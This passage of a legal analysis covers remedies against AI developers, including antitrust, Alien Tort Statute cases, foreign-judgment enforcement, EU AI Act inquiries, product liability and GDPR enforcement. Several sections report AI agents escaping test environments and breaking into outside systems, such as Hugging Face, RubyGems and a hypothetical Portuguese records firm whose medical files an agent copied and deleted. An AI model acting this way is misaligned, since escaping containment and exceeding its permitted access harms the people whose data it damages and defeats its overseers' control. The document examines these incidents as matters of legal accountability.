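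American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. Companies that separately reach the same decision don't break this law, and in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the US Supreme Court required claimants to allege facts that suggest an agreement. A public essay and sympathetic replies from competitors would probably not be enough. Private messages in which executives promised to delay particular models would be much stronger evidence, but claimants may have to survive a motion to dismiss before they can demand such messages.

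If there was an agreement, good intentions might not make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous. An agreement to hold back technology can also be a restraint of trade. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled by promising not to conspire in this way. The AI companies would say that, unlike the carmakers, they were delaying something that threatened the public, but after *Professional Engineers* they can't be confident that a court would accept the distinction.

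The subscribers also have to prove that without the agreement they would have received better models sooner or paid less for them. This is difficult because nobody knows what the companies would have released. A judge could dismiss the suit for failure to prove a loss, without deciding whether a safety agreement is legal.

Developers can slow down in some ways without breaking antitrust law. Each can pause on its own, as OpenAI did in September. They can also lobby together for a law slowing all of them, because courts protect joint petitions to the government even when the petitioners want less competition. If a legislature required a slowdown, or a judge ordered one in a case like Florida's, a company that obeyed would have a good defence against a claim that it had conspired with its competitors.

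## Suits by people harmed in other countries

A person harmed abroad by an American developer can sue in the United States, where the company keeps most of its evidence and money, but the main risk is that a judge will decline to hear the case. She can also sue at home and then ask an American court to enforce the judgment, though the main risk there is that the judgment is never paid.

### The Alien Tort Statute

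Victims of human-rights abuses abroad once had a special way to sue in American courts. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 gives federal courts jurisdiction over a claim by a foreigner "for a tort only" that violates international law or an American treaty. Congress passed it after diplomatic trouble over an assault on a French diplomat in Philadelphia and the arrest of a Dutch ambassador's servant in New York. Lawyers hardly used it for almost 200 years.

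In *Filártiga v. Peña-Irala* (1980), an appeals court in New York allowed a Paraguayan family to use the Alien Tort Statute to sue a police officer who had tortured their son to death in Paraguay. The family won about $10.4 million but never collected it, because the officer had been deported. Other victims brought similar claims, increasingly against companies, and the Supreme Court narrowed the statute in four decisions.

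| Case | Claim | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004) | A Mexican doctor sued over the abduction that brought him to trial in the United States | Judges may allow claims only for breaches of rules as precise and widely accepted as the ban on piracy |
| *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum* (2013) | Nigerians accused oil companies of helping soldiers to suppress protests | The statute does not cover conduct outside the United States |
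| *Jesner v. Arab Bank* (2018) | Victims of attacks in Israel and the Palestinian territories accused a Jordanian bank of financing terrorists | Foreign companies cannot be sued under it |
| *Nestlé v. Doe* (2021) | Malians said they had been enslaved as children on cocoa farms that supplied American companies | General business decisions made in the United States are not enough |

### Cisco v. Doe

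After *Nestlé*, an American company could still face a claim if it had done the harmful work in the United States. Members of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, had filed such a claim against the technology company Cisco in 2011. They alleged that its engineers in San Jose had designed and upgraded a surveillance system called Golden Shield, knowing that the Chinese authorities would use it to find believers and torture them. A trial judge dismissed the case in 2014, and an appeals court revived it in 2023. No court tested the allegations, because the parties spent 15 years arguing over whether the law allowed the claim.

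In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*, decided on 23 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Alien Tort Statute of 1789 gives courts jurisdiction but gives nobody a right to sue. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that only Congress should create such a right. She also thought suits under the statute were bound to interfere with foreign policy. Even with an American defendant, a judge would have to decide whether Chinese officials had committed torture.

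One claimant had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which lets victims claim damages from a person who "subjects" someone to torture. The court held that "subjects" does not cover people who merely assist the torturer. The votes were 6–3 on the older statute and 8–1 on the 1991 act, according to FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Closes the Door on Alien Tort Claims*.

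Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the majority had overruled *Sosa* without admitting it. She argued that the first Congress expected judges to recognise claims under international law, and that Thomas Jefferson read the statute that way in 1792. She also pointed out that Congress and successive administrations had condemned the persecution of Falun Gong, and that China had not objected to the lawsuit. That is a good answer to the foreign-policy concern in this case, but the majority did not base its decision on the facts about China, so a future claimant with an even less controversial case would also lose.

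The dissent cited a study that found only 300 suits under the statute up to 2022, of which 52 succeeded. Neither opinion gives the number of the 52 that ended in a judgment for money. Some were presumably settlements, since the study counted the other 248 suits as dismissed, and the majority noted that few claimants had won a final judgment while many more had settled. The statute was probably most useful for bargaining, and claimants can no longer use it for that either.

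The majority left three old claims in place: piracy, offences against ambassadors and violations of safe conduct (a government's promise to let someone travel unharmed). Torture victims can still sue the individuals who tortured them or ordered the torture, but the 1991 act does not allow claims against companies. A separate trafficking law lets victims of forced labour sue businesses that knowingly benefit from that labour.

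*Cisco* matters most to AI developers that sell to governments. A dissident who says that a developer knowingly helped the police find her can no longer rely on international law in an American court. The Portuguese patients lose nothing by the decision, because a developer's carelessness, even when its agent breaks into a records firm, was never in the same legal category as piracy or torture.

### Negligence claims and the more convenient court

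Foreigners can still sue an American company for ordinary negligence. A California state court can hear such a claim, and so can a federal court if more than $75,000 is in dispute. But under a doctrine called *forum non conveniens*, a judge can decline the case if a court in another country is available and much better placed to hear it. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), which concerned a plane crash in Scotland, the US Supreme Court held that a foreign claimant's choice of an American court deserves less weight than an American's. It also held that less generous law in the other country is seldom a reason to keep the case.

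The doctrine can be very valuable to a defendant. After gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, India sued the company in New York on behalf of the victims. A federal judge sent the litigation to India, where the company settled in 1989 for $470 million, about a seventh of what the government had demanded.

*Stangvik v. Shiley* (1991) is closer to the AI cases. Families of Swedish and Norwegian patients sued a California company over heart valves it designed and made in the state. California's Supreme Court agreed that the cases belonged in Scandinavia, where the patients had been treated. The company had promised to accept the Scandinavian courts' jurisdiction, make its documents and staff available, and pay any final judgment. OpenAI wants the Tumbler Ridge suits moved to Canada for similar reasons.

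### Claims against parent companies

Courts in Britain, the Netherlands and Canada have heard several claims against multinational companies over harm in poorer countries. The usual obstacle is that owning a subsidiary does not by itself make a parent company liable for what the subsidiary does. Claimants must either show that the parent itself did something wrong, or sue the subsidiary alongside it.

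| Case | Allegation | Ruling | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (UK, 2019) | A subsidiary's copper mine polluted water used by Zambian villagers | The case could go to trial in England | Settled in 2021 for an undisclosed sum |
| *Nevsun v. Araya* (Canada, 2020) | Eritreans were forced to work at a mine that Nevsun partly owned | The case could go to trial in Canada | Settled in 2020 for an undisclosed sum |
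| Nigerian farmers v. Shell (Netherlands, 2021) | Oil spills ruined farmland and fishponds | Shell's Nigerian subsidiary was liable for spills at two villages | €15 million, agreed in 2022 |
| *Okpabi v. Shell* (UK, 2021) | Oil polluted two Nigerian communities | The case could go to trial in England | None so far; trial due in 2027 |

In *Vedanta*, the UK Supreme Court held that a parent's responsibility depends on how far it took over, supervised or advised on the dangerous activity. The parent's published claims that it controls standards across the group can count as evidence. The judges thought Zambia was the natural place for the trial but kept the case because the villagers were unlikely to find the money and lawyers they needed there. In *Okpabi*, the court added that judges should not settle the parent's role before the claimants have seen its internal documents. An AI developer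 that publishes a safety framework for its whole group but leaves testing to a subsidiary could be creating similar evidence against itself.

Canada's Supreme Court considered almost the same question as *Cisco* and reached the opposite result. It refused, by five votes to four, to dismiss the Eritreans' claims that Nevsun had broken international law against slavery and forced labour. The majority held only that the claims were not bound to fail, and the case settled before a court decided whether they succeeded.

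The Dutch case is the only one in the table in which a court found a company liable. The Hague appeal court also ordered the parent company and its subsidiary to install a leak-detection system on one pipeline. The farmers sued in 2008 and waited 14 years for the money. In November 2025, after a full trial, the English High Court held the mining company BHP liable for a dam collapse in Brazil, but left compensation to a later trial.

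These courts are most useful against companies based in their own countries, but most frontier developers are American. The main exception is Google DeepMind, which is based in London. If its staff caused an accident abroad, the victims could sue it directly in England without proving that it controlled anyone else.

### The Kenyan cases over content moderators

Kenya has gone further than most countries in letting people sue a frontier developer locally. Meta hired a contractor, Sama, whose workers in Nairobi reviewed violent and abusive Facebook posts. Sama also labelled disturbing text for OpenAI, and *Time* reported in 2023 that some of the labellers took home less than $2 an hour. The lawsuits over Facebook may therefore help decide who is responsible for the people who prepare data for AI models.

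Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, sued Meta and Sama in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, union-busting and inadequate mental-health care. In March 2023, after Sama's contract ended, 183 moderators sued over their dismissal. According to Nothias in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, they said Meta had told its next contractor not to hire them. Meta replied in both cases that it was a foreign company and did not employ moderators in Kenya.

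The judges were unconvinced. In June 2023 one of them called Facebook the moderators' "true employer", partly because they worked on Facebook's software, according to Foxglove (2023), a British group that supports the claimants. He also ordered the company to provide psychiatric care while the case continued. Mediation failed that autumn, and in December a judge declined to hold Meta in contempt of court. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal confirmed that Meta could face trial, MyJoyOnline reported.

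The moderators are still waiting for a final decision. A judge had promised rulings in both cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed them (allAfrica, *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners*, 2026). Another 30 former moderators have sued for 3.6 billion shillings, or roughly $28 million (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). In November, campaigners were still calling for the workers to be compensated (Ngugi, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, 2026).

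### Violence in Ethiopia and Myanmar

A third Kenyan case concerns Facebook's users. In October 2021, during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, posts on Facebook accused Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor, of links with the rebels. Three weeks after the first post, gunmen followed him home and killed him. His son Abrham Meareg sued Meta in Nairobi in December 2022 with Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty International legal adviser who had also been targeted, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional group. They say that Facebook's algorithms promoted hatred and that Meta moderated African posts less carefully than others. They want a $2.4 billion fund for victims, according to allAfrica's *Amnesty Welcomes Kenya Court Ruling Allowing $2.4b Lawsuit Against Meta*.

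In *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025), Meta asked the High Court of Kenya to end the case, arguing that its terms of service required users to sue in the United States and that Kenya's constitution does not apply abroad. The judge refused. He held that the court could consider whether decisions by moderators in Kenya had affected human rights elsewhere, and he asked the chief justice to appoint at least three judges to hear the case. He also stressed that a court should strike out a claim only if it is plainly hopeless, so his ruling is little indication of who will win.

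Nearly four years after the claim began, the parties were still arguing about preliminary matters. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) reported that Meta was due to oppose new evidence on 12 November 2026. Gathimba also argued that Kenya's government, which wants outsourcing jobs, had in effect taken Meta's side. Future claimants may find it harder to sue in Kenya, because the judge relied on the presence of moderators in Nairobi and Sama stopped moderating there in March 2023.

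Rohingya refugees made similar allegations against Meta in California and lost. The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority whom Myanmar's army drove from their villages in 2017. Two women filed a proposed class action claiming that Facebook's design had encouraged the hatred behind the attacks. They sought $150 billion, according to Courthouse News' *Meta faces appeal of $150 billion hate speech lawsuit*. The trial judge dismissed the suit because the women had missed a two-year deadline. They had sued about three years after a report commissioned by Facebook found that the company had done too little to prevent incitement, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*.

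In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 28 April 2026 for a different reason, Meta's immunity under Section 230 for users' posts. The women had hoped to avoid Section 230 by relying on Myanmar's law, but the court refused to let foreign law displace a federal statute, according to *Ninth Circuit shuts down Section 230 argument* on internetcases. *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, objected that the judges had raised the issue themselves and could have relied on the deadline instead. The women asked a larger panel to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request in June, according to Curley's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* (2026).

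The Ethiopian claimants have so far avoided that defence by suing in Kenya. But if they win and Meta refuses to pay, they will probably have to enforce the judgment in California, where Meta can argue that it conflicts with the public policy behind Section 230.

### Chevron's unpaid judgment in Ecuador

Residents of the Ecuadorian Amazon have sued both abroad and at home. In 1993 they sued the oil company Texaco in New York over pollution from its former operations. Texaco argued that the case belonged in Ecuador, and in 2002 an appeals court agreed. Chevron, which had bought Texaco, then had to defend the claim in Ecuador, where the residents won in 2011. The country's highest court later set the award at $9.5 billion, but Chevron had almost nothing left in Ecuador for the residents to seize.

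In 2014 a federal judge in New York found that the residents' lawyer, Steven Donziger, and his team had obtained the judgment by fraud, secretly writing it themselves and promising the Ecuadorian judge $500,000. Donziger denied this, and his supporters pointed out that Chevron had paid the main witness to the alleged bribe. An appeals court upheld the findings in 2016, so the residents could not enforce the award in the United States.

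The residents also tried to enforce the judgment in Canada, where Chevron has a large subsidiary. Canada's Supreme Court let the case proceed in 2015, but the Ontario courts held that the subsidiary did not owe its parent's debts. Courts in Brazil and Argentina also refused to enforce the judgment. More than 30 years after the first lawsuit, the residents have collected nothing from Chevron under the judgment.

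Few cases involve findings of fraud like these, but an honest claimant could still fail for the reason the Ontario courts gave. An American developer may earn billions in a country through a local subsidiary while owning little there in its own name. European regulators have had a similar problem with Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company that has not paid their fines.

### Enforcing a foreign judgment in California

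No treaty obliges the United States to enforce a Portuguese civil judgment. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 applies in Portugal, but the United States has signed but not ratified it. California's statute on foreign judgments is fairly favorable to foreign claimants, and the state's courts do not retry the case. They must refuse enforcement if the foreign legal system is unfair or the foreign court lacked jurisdiction over the defendant. They may also refuse because of fraud, a conflict with public policy or serious doubts about the particular court's integrity.

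A Portuguese judgment should easily pass the fairness test. Jurisdiction is the greater difficulty, because the Californian court will apply its own view of when a foreign court may judge an absent company. Under the statute, several connections are sufficient, such as a claim arising from business the company did through an office in the foreign country. The foreign court also has jurisdiction if the company defended the case voluntarily, unless it appeared only to contest that jurisdiction.

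If the developer stayed away, the claimants would need to show some other sufficient connection with Portugal. American judges often ask whether the defendant aimed its conduct at the place where the harm occurred. The developer would say that none of its employees chose Portugal and that the agent found the records firm by itself. The claimants could answer that a company that runs a hacking agent is responsible for where the agent goes. Precedents about human defendants give little guidance on this. If a court accepted the developer's argument, judgments would be harder to enforce against companies that had kept less control over their agents.

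### The Portuguese claimants' choice

The patients would probably do best to sue in California first. American lawyers often take injury claims for a share of the winnings, which Portugal's professional rules forbid. Awards for pain and suffering are usually much higher than in Portugal, and the patients could question the engineers who had seen the earlier escape. The developer would ask the judge to send the case to Portugal, where the doctors, the medical records and the damaged backup are. But the test settings, agent logs and internal warnings are in California, so it is hard to predict how the judge would rule.

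The patients could benefit even if they lost on that point. They could ask the judge to release the developer only if it promised to accept Portuguese jurisdiction, produce its logs and staff, and pay the final judgment, as the valve manufacturer did in *Stangvik*. These promises would make a judgment much easier to enforce. Their wording would matter. Texaco, for example, reserved the right to contest enforcement when it agreed to be sued in Ecuador.

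The records firm has more reason to start at home. A Portuguese court would probably accept jurisdiction because the damage happened in Portugal, and the firm's witnesses could testify in their own language. The firm would get less access to the developer's files under Portuguese procedure, but a US federal statute lets foreign litigants ask an American court to order someone to produce evidence for use abroad. The firm could therefore sue in Lisbon and ask a court in California to order the developer to produce the agent's logs.

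A Portuguese judgment is also enforceable throughout the EU, even against an American company. The firm could try to seize money that European customers owe the developer, or shares the developer holds directly in an Irish subsidiary. It could not simply take money from the subsidiary's bank account, because that money legally belongs to the subsidiary and not its parent, as the Ontario court held in the Ecuadorians' case.

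The claimants should not wait for one court to refuse them before approaching the other, because a dispute over where to hold the trial can outlast either filing period. California generally allows two years for a personal-injury claim, and Portugal allows three years from the time the victim learns of her right to compensation.

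## Complaints, fines and collective actions in the European Union

The people harmed in the Portuguese example could also complain to a regulator. A complaint is free and needs no lawyer, and in the EU it can contribute to a fine of billions of euros. However, the victims would have to sue separately for compensation.

### Who can complain under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) applies to companies anywhere in the world that put AI models or products on the European market. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products are lawful. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act gives the complainant no right to a decision.

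A national authority can do little about the models themselves. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it acts through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has also had exclusive competence, recorded by Digital Policy Alert, over most products that a developer builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT. Evidence can reach the regulators in several ways:

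| Who | Where to report | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Any person or organisation | National market surveillance authority | The authority must take the complaint into account |
| A user of an AI product | The Commission's online compliance tool | A confidential tip |
| A worker at an AI company | The Commission's whistleblower tool | A confidential tip; EU law bans retaliation |
| A business that builds on a general-purpose model | AI Office | A formal complaint against the model's developer |
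| The scientific panel | AI Office | A "qualified alert", after which the Commission can evaluate the model |

The Commission launched the two online tools, described in Fortune (2026), shortly before its new powers began. EU whistleblower protection is broader than SB 53's because it is not limited to safety staff. But an engineer in San Francisco may be unable to use European law against her employer.

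The scientific panel of 60 independent experts can issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. On 9 October 2026, the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the European Commission. A researcher with good evidence might do better to approach a panel member than to file a complaint, because the AI Office chose these experts for their technical judgement.

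### The Commission's powers over frontier models

Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks such as loss of control, secure their models and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until a year later, as Tech Policy Press noted. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

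The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). For Meta, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $6 billion, several thousand times the maximum for one violation of California's law. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, but it can also fine a developer for withholding information or refusing access to a model.

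Market restrictions may be less effective than they sound. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out that a provider can say it has shut down the offending model and is using another (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). He suggested that regulators spell out the precautions they might require, such as cutting off internet access until a developer fixes the problem.

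The AI Office is also small for this task. Before the new powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Fortune reported that the EU was adding 38 people.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

In late July 2026 the Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Once it had formal powers, it began by sending information requests, which had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia by 26 August, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. In the requests on safety, the Commission asked how developers protect their models, allow outside testing and monitor models after release.

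The inquiry into the break-ins became public in October. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and whether they had affected organisations based in the EU.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed the report two days later. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. As of 6 December the Commission had not announced a formal investigation or accused either company of a breach.

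One possible charge is failing to report an incident. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, which was reportable under the Act, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026). But the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI filed no report about an escape in May, when its models interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Soares wrote that the Act required a report.

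The timing of the break-ins could help the companies. Most of the known ones happened before the Commission gained the power to impose fines on 2 August, and EU law restricts retroactive penalties. The Commission would have a stronger case if it showed that inadequate risk assessment or monitoring had continued after that date.

### Whether the research exemption covers escaped agents

The AI Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its release, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the drafters did not foresee agents escaping from tests. The Commission's public guidance seems to support him, since it describes research, development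 and prototyping before release as outside the Act.

An unnamed official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Officials compare such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

That comparison is a good reason to regulate escapes, but it is a weak reading of the text. The exemption ends when the developer places the model on the market, which means supplying it commercially, and an agent breaking into a company's servers is not commercial supply. The exemption also excludes "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system's intended use, and a developer that believed its agent was offline had not planned one.

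The Commission has a better argument if the model was already on sale in Europe, because the exemption covers only testing "prior to" release. The Act also requires developers to address systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale or use. The Commission told Soares that the duties run from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. This reading is convincing for a model that eventually reaches customers, but less so for one that never does.

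That gap matters in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI said an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argued that even a model used only inside the company may fall under the Act. The Act's preamble offers some support, because it exempts purely internal use only if that use is not essential to providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights. A developer that uses an unreleased model to build its next commercial one might not qualify. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) set out four arguments for covering internal use, but also examined an obstacle, the separate exception for models made solely for scientific research.

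If the Commission fines either company, the EU's courts will probably have to settle the question. If the courts side with the developers, the Act would not cover the riskiest tests when a model is newest and its behaviour least familiar.

### The new rules on defective software

The revised Product Liability Directive (2024), which concerns compensation, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must put it into national law by the same date. If a country is late, its residents cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company.

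The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. American judges still disagree about whether software is a product. Under the directive, the manufacturer is strictly liable if a defect causes a covered injury or loss. Free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses, or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the court will then presume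 it. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

If a Portuguese teenager died after months of conversations with a newly released chatbot, as in *Raine*, the parents could demand the developer's safety tests and would not necessarily have to explain which part of the model's training had failed. They might still have trouble if their case rested on a single piece of bad advice, because the directive's preamble states that information is not a product. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a product-liability claim by a newspaper reader who had followed a health tip that mistakenly told her to leave grated horseradish on her skin for hours instead of minutes. The parents would do better to criticise the chatbot's design, such as weak age checks, as the mother in *Garcia* did.

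Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the victim used the property only for professional purposes, and loss of data, unless the victim used the data for any professional purpose. It does not cover purely financial losses.

A victim can also sue the importer or authorised representative of a foreign manufacturer, so she might not have to enforce a judgment in California. The AI Act requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, but a court would have to decide whether that representative is also liable under the directive.

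The Portuguese patients would fare no better than under American product liability, since the directive also excuses a manufacturer that never put the product on the market. The legal scholar Gianmarco Gori asked in Soares's article whether a developer should escape liability simply because it did not want a product to leave its control, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent this.

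### Two weaker laws on corporate fault

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 for claims based on fault, could have filled part of this gap. If a claimant showed that a company had broken a duty of care, a court could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. Both businesses and individuals could have used the rule. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

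The EU has also weakened its directive on corporate due diligence. The 2024 version required large companies to look for and prevent harm to human rights and the environment in their operations and supply chains, and gave victims a common European right to compensation. Amendments adopted in early 2026 removed that right and limited the duties to very large companies. A foreign company is covered only if its turnover in the EU exceeds €1.5 billion, and companies need not comply until 2029. Victims must now find a basis for liability in national law, but if they do, the directive still entitles them to full compensation. The directive was designed more for supply chains, such as the Kenyan moderators' work for Meta, than for an AI agent that escapes from a test.

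### Collective actions

Few people will sue a developer over a small loss, so EU law lets approved organisations, such as consumer associations, sue for many consumers at once. Under the Representative Actions Directive (2020), these organisations can seek an injunction, compensation or both. They can use such actions to enforce laws including the AI Act and the rules on data protection and defective products. Each country decides whether consumers must opt in to a claim for compensation or are included unless they opt out.

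An earlier case showed why this was needed. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, tried to sue Facebook in Vienna on behalf of thousands of users. In 2018 the Court of Justice held that he could bring his own claim in Austria, but not the claims other users had assigned to him.

No collective action has yet stopped a frontier developer from training a model. In May 2025 a German consumer association asked a court in Cologne to prevent Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court refused in a preliminary ruling four days before the training was due to start. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in using the data and had taken steps to protect users.

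Portugal is a promising place for such claims. Its constitutional right to sue in the public interest, called "popular action", also covers consumer claims and lets the claimant represent everyone affected who does not opt out. But as in American class actions, the patients' differing injuries would make it hard to decide compensation collectively.

### Twelve years of data-protection complaints

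Data protection offers the best evidence of how European complaints work in practice. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. Unlike the AI Act, it also lets complainants go to court if a regulator ignores them or wrongly rejects their complaint.

Schrems's best-known case shows that a complaint can have large effects but take years to resolve. In 2013 he complained to Ireland's data-protection regulator that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could obtain it. When the regulator declined to investigate, Schrems challenged the decision in the Irish High Court, which put questions to the Court of Justice. In 2015 that court struck down the agreement under which thousands of companies sent data to the United States, and in 2020 it struck down the replacement. In 2023 the Irish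 regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion and ordered it to suspend the transfers. Meta appealed, and a third agreement between the EU and the United States took effect before the transfers had to stop.

One student's complaint brought down two international agreements, but Facebook kept sending data across the Atlantic. Fines are also slow to collect. By 2025 the Irish regulator had imposed more than €3 billion in fines, mostly on American technology companies, but had collected only about €20 million because most of the large cases were under appeal.

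Italy acted much faster against OpenAI. In March 2023 its regulator ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there. OpenAI restored service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. In December 2024 the regulator fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training on personal data without a proper legal basis. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later.

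Ireland's regulator had a similar success in August 2024, when it asked the High Court to stop the social network X from using Europeans' posts to train the chatbot Grok. X agreed within days to suspend the practice and later made the commitment permanent. An urgent order appears to work well when a company wants to keep serving European customers and can comply without giving up its main product.

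Clearview AI had no such reason to cooperate. The American company collected billions of photographs from the internet and sold facial-recognition searches to police forces. Individuals and campaign groups across Europe complained, and four EU regulators fined the company.

| Country | Year | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 and 2023 | €20 million, then €5.2 million for failing to comply |
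| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

The penalties total €95.7 million, and no regulator has announced receiving any of the money. Clearview has no office in the EU and says the GDPR does not apply to it. In the United States, where claimants could reach the company, it agreed to give people in a privacy class action a 23% stake. A judge approved that settlement in 2025.

Frontier developers resemble Meta more than Clearview because they have European customers and usually European subsidiaries, so the Commission can probably make them pay fines eventually. It would have much less power over a developer that withdrew from Europe and continued to test its agents in California.

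### How a dispute reaches the Court of Justice

Schrems could not have sued Facebook at the Court of Justice, because the court does not hear disputes between private parties directly. It sits in Luxembourg and is separate from the European Court of Human Rights. A national judge who is unsure what EU law means can pause a case and ask the court. A country's highest court generally must ask if the answer is unclear and would affect the result. The reply usually takes well over a year. It binds courts throughout the EU, and the national judge then applies it to the facts.

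A citizen who wants to challenge an EU law or decision directly must normally show that it affects her in a way that sets her apart from everybody else, unless it is addressed to her. In 2018 Armando Carvalho, a Portuguese forester who had lost trees to wildfire, joined other families in asking the EU's courts to require deeper cuts in greenhouse-gas emissions. The Court of Justice rejected their case in 2021 because climate change affects everyone in one way or another. A citizen who sued the EU for doing too little about superintelligence would meet the same objection.

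The rules also favour developers over complainants. A developer that is fined can appeal to the EU's General Court, which can cancel or reduce the fine. If the Commission does not act on a complaint, the complainant can rarely force it to investigate. They can complain to the European Ombudsman about delay or poor administration, but the Ombudsman can only make recommendations.

### What the Portuguese claimants could obtain

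The patients' injuries would count as a serious incident under the AI Act if the Act applied. That is doubtful, because the model was unreleased and the developer was testing it in California. The Act would apply only if the Commission's argument about escapes succeeded, and even then any fine would go to the EU's budget.

A data-protection claim against the developer would also be uncertain. Its agent copied and deleted medical files, but the GDPR applies to a company's activities outside Europe mainly when they involve offering goods or services to people in the EU or monitoring their behaviour. If the developer had an Irish subsidiary, the patients could try to connect the test to that subsidiary's work, but this would be hard if its staff only sold subscriptions.

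The records firm would have no such defence. In a 2023 case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held that an organisation responsible for personal data must prove that its security was appropriate. It also held that a well-founded fear of misuse can be enough for compensation. Because the firm left a password exposed, the patients might recover money more easily from it, even though it was the attack's first victim, than from the company that built the AI that carried it out.

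To hold the developer liable, they would probably rely on ordinary Portuguese law, which a European court would normally apply because the damage occurred in Portugal. Under article 493 of the Civil Code, anyone who causes harm through a dangerous activity must pay compensation unless they prove that they took every precaution the circumstances required. No precedent establishes that testing a hacking agent is a dangerous activity. If a judge accepted that it was, the developer would have to justify resuming its tests after the first escape. The records firm could also claim for its deleted files under article 493, which protects businesses as well as people.

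## Human-rights courts and UN committees

The Portuguese patients could also bring a complaint against their own government. Human-rights law requires states to take reasonable steps to protect people from harm by others, a duty lawyers call a positive obligation. International human-rights courts hear complaints only against states, so a case affects the developer only if the state loses and then regulates it more strictly.

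*López Ostra v. Spain* (1994) is an early example. A company ran an unlicensed plant for tannery waste twelve metres from Gregoria López Ostra's home, and the fumes made her family ill. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg held that Spain had failed to protect her and ordered it to pay her 4 million pesetas (about €24,000). The company was not a party to the case.

### How a case proceeds in Strasbourg

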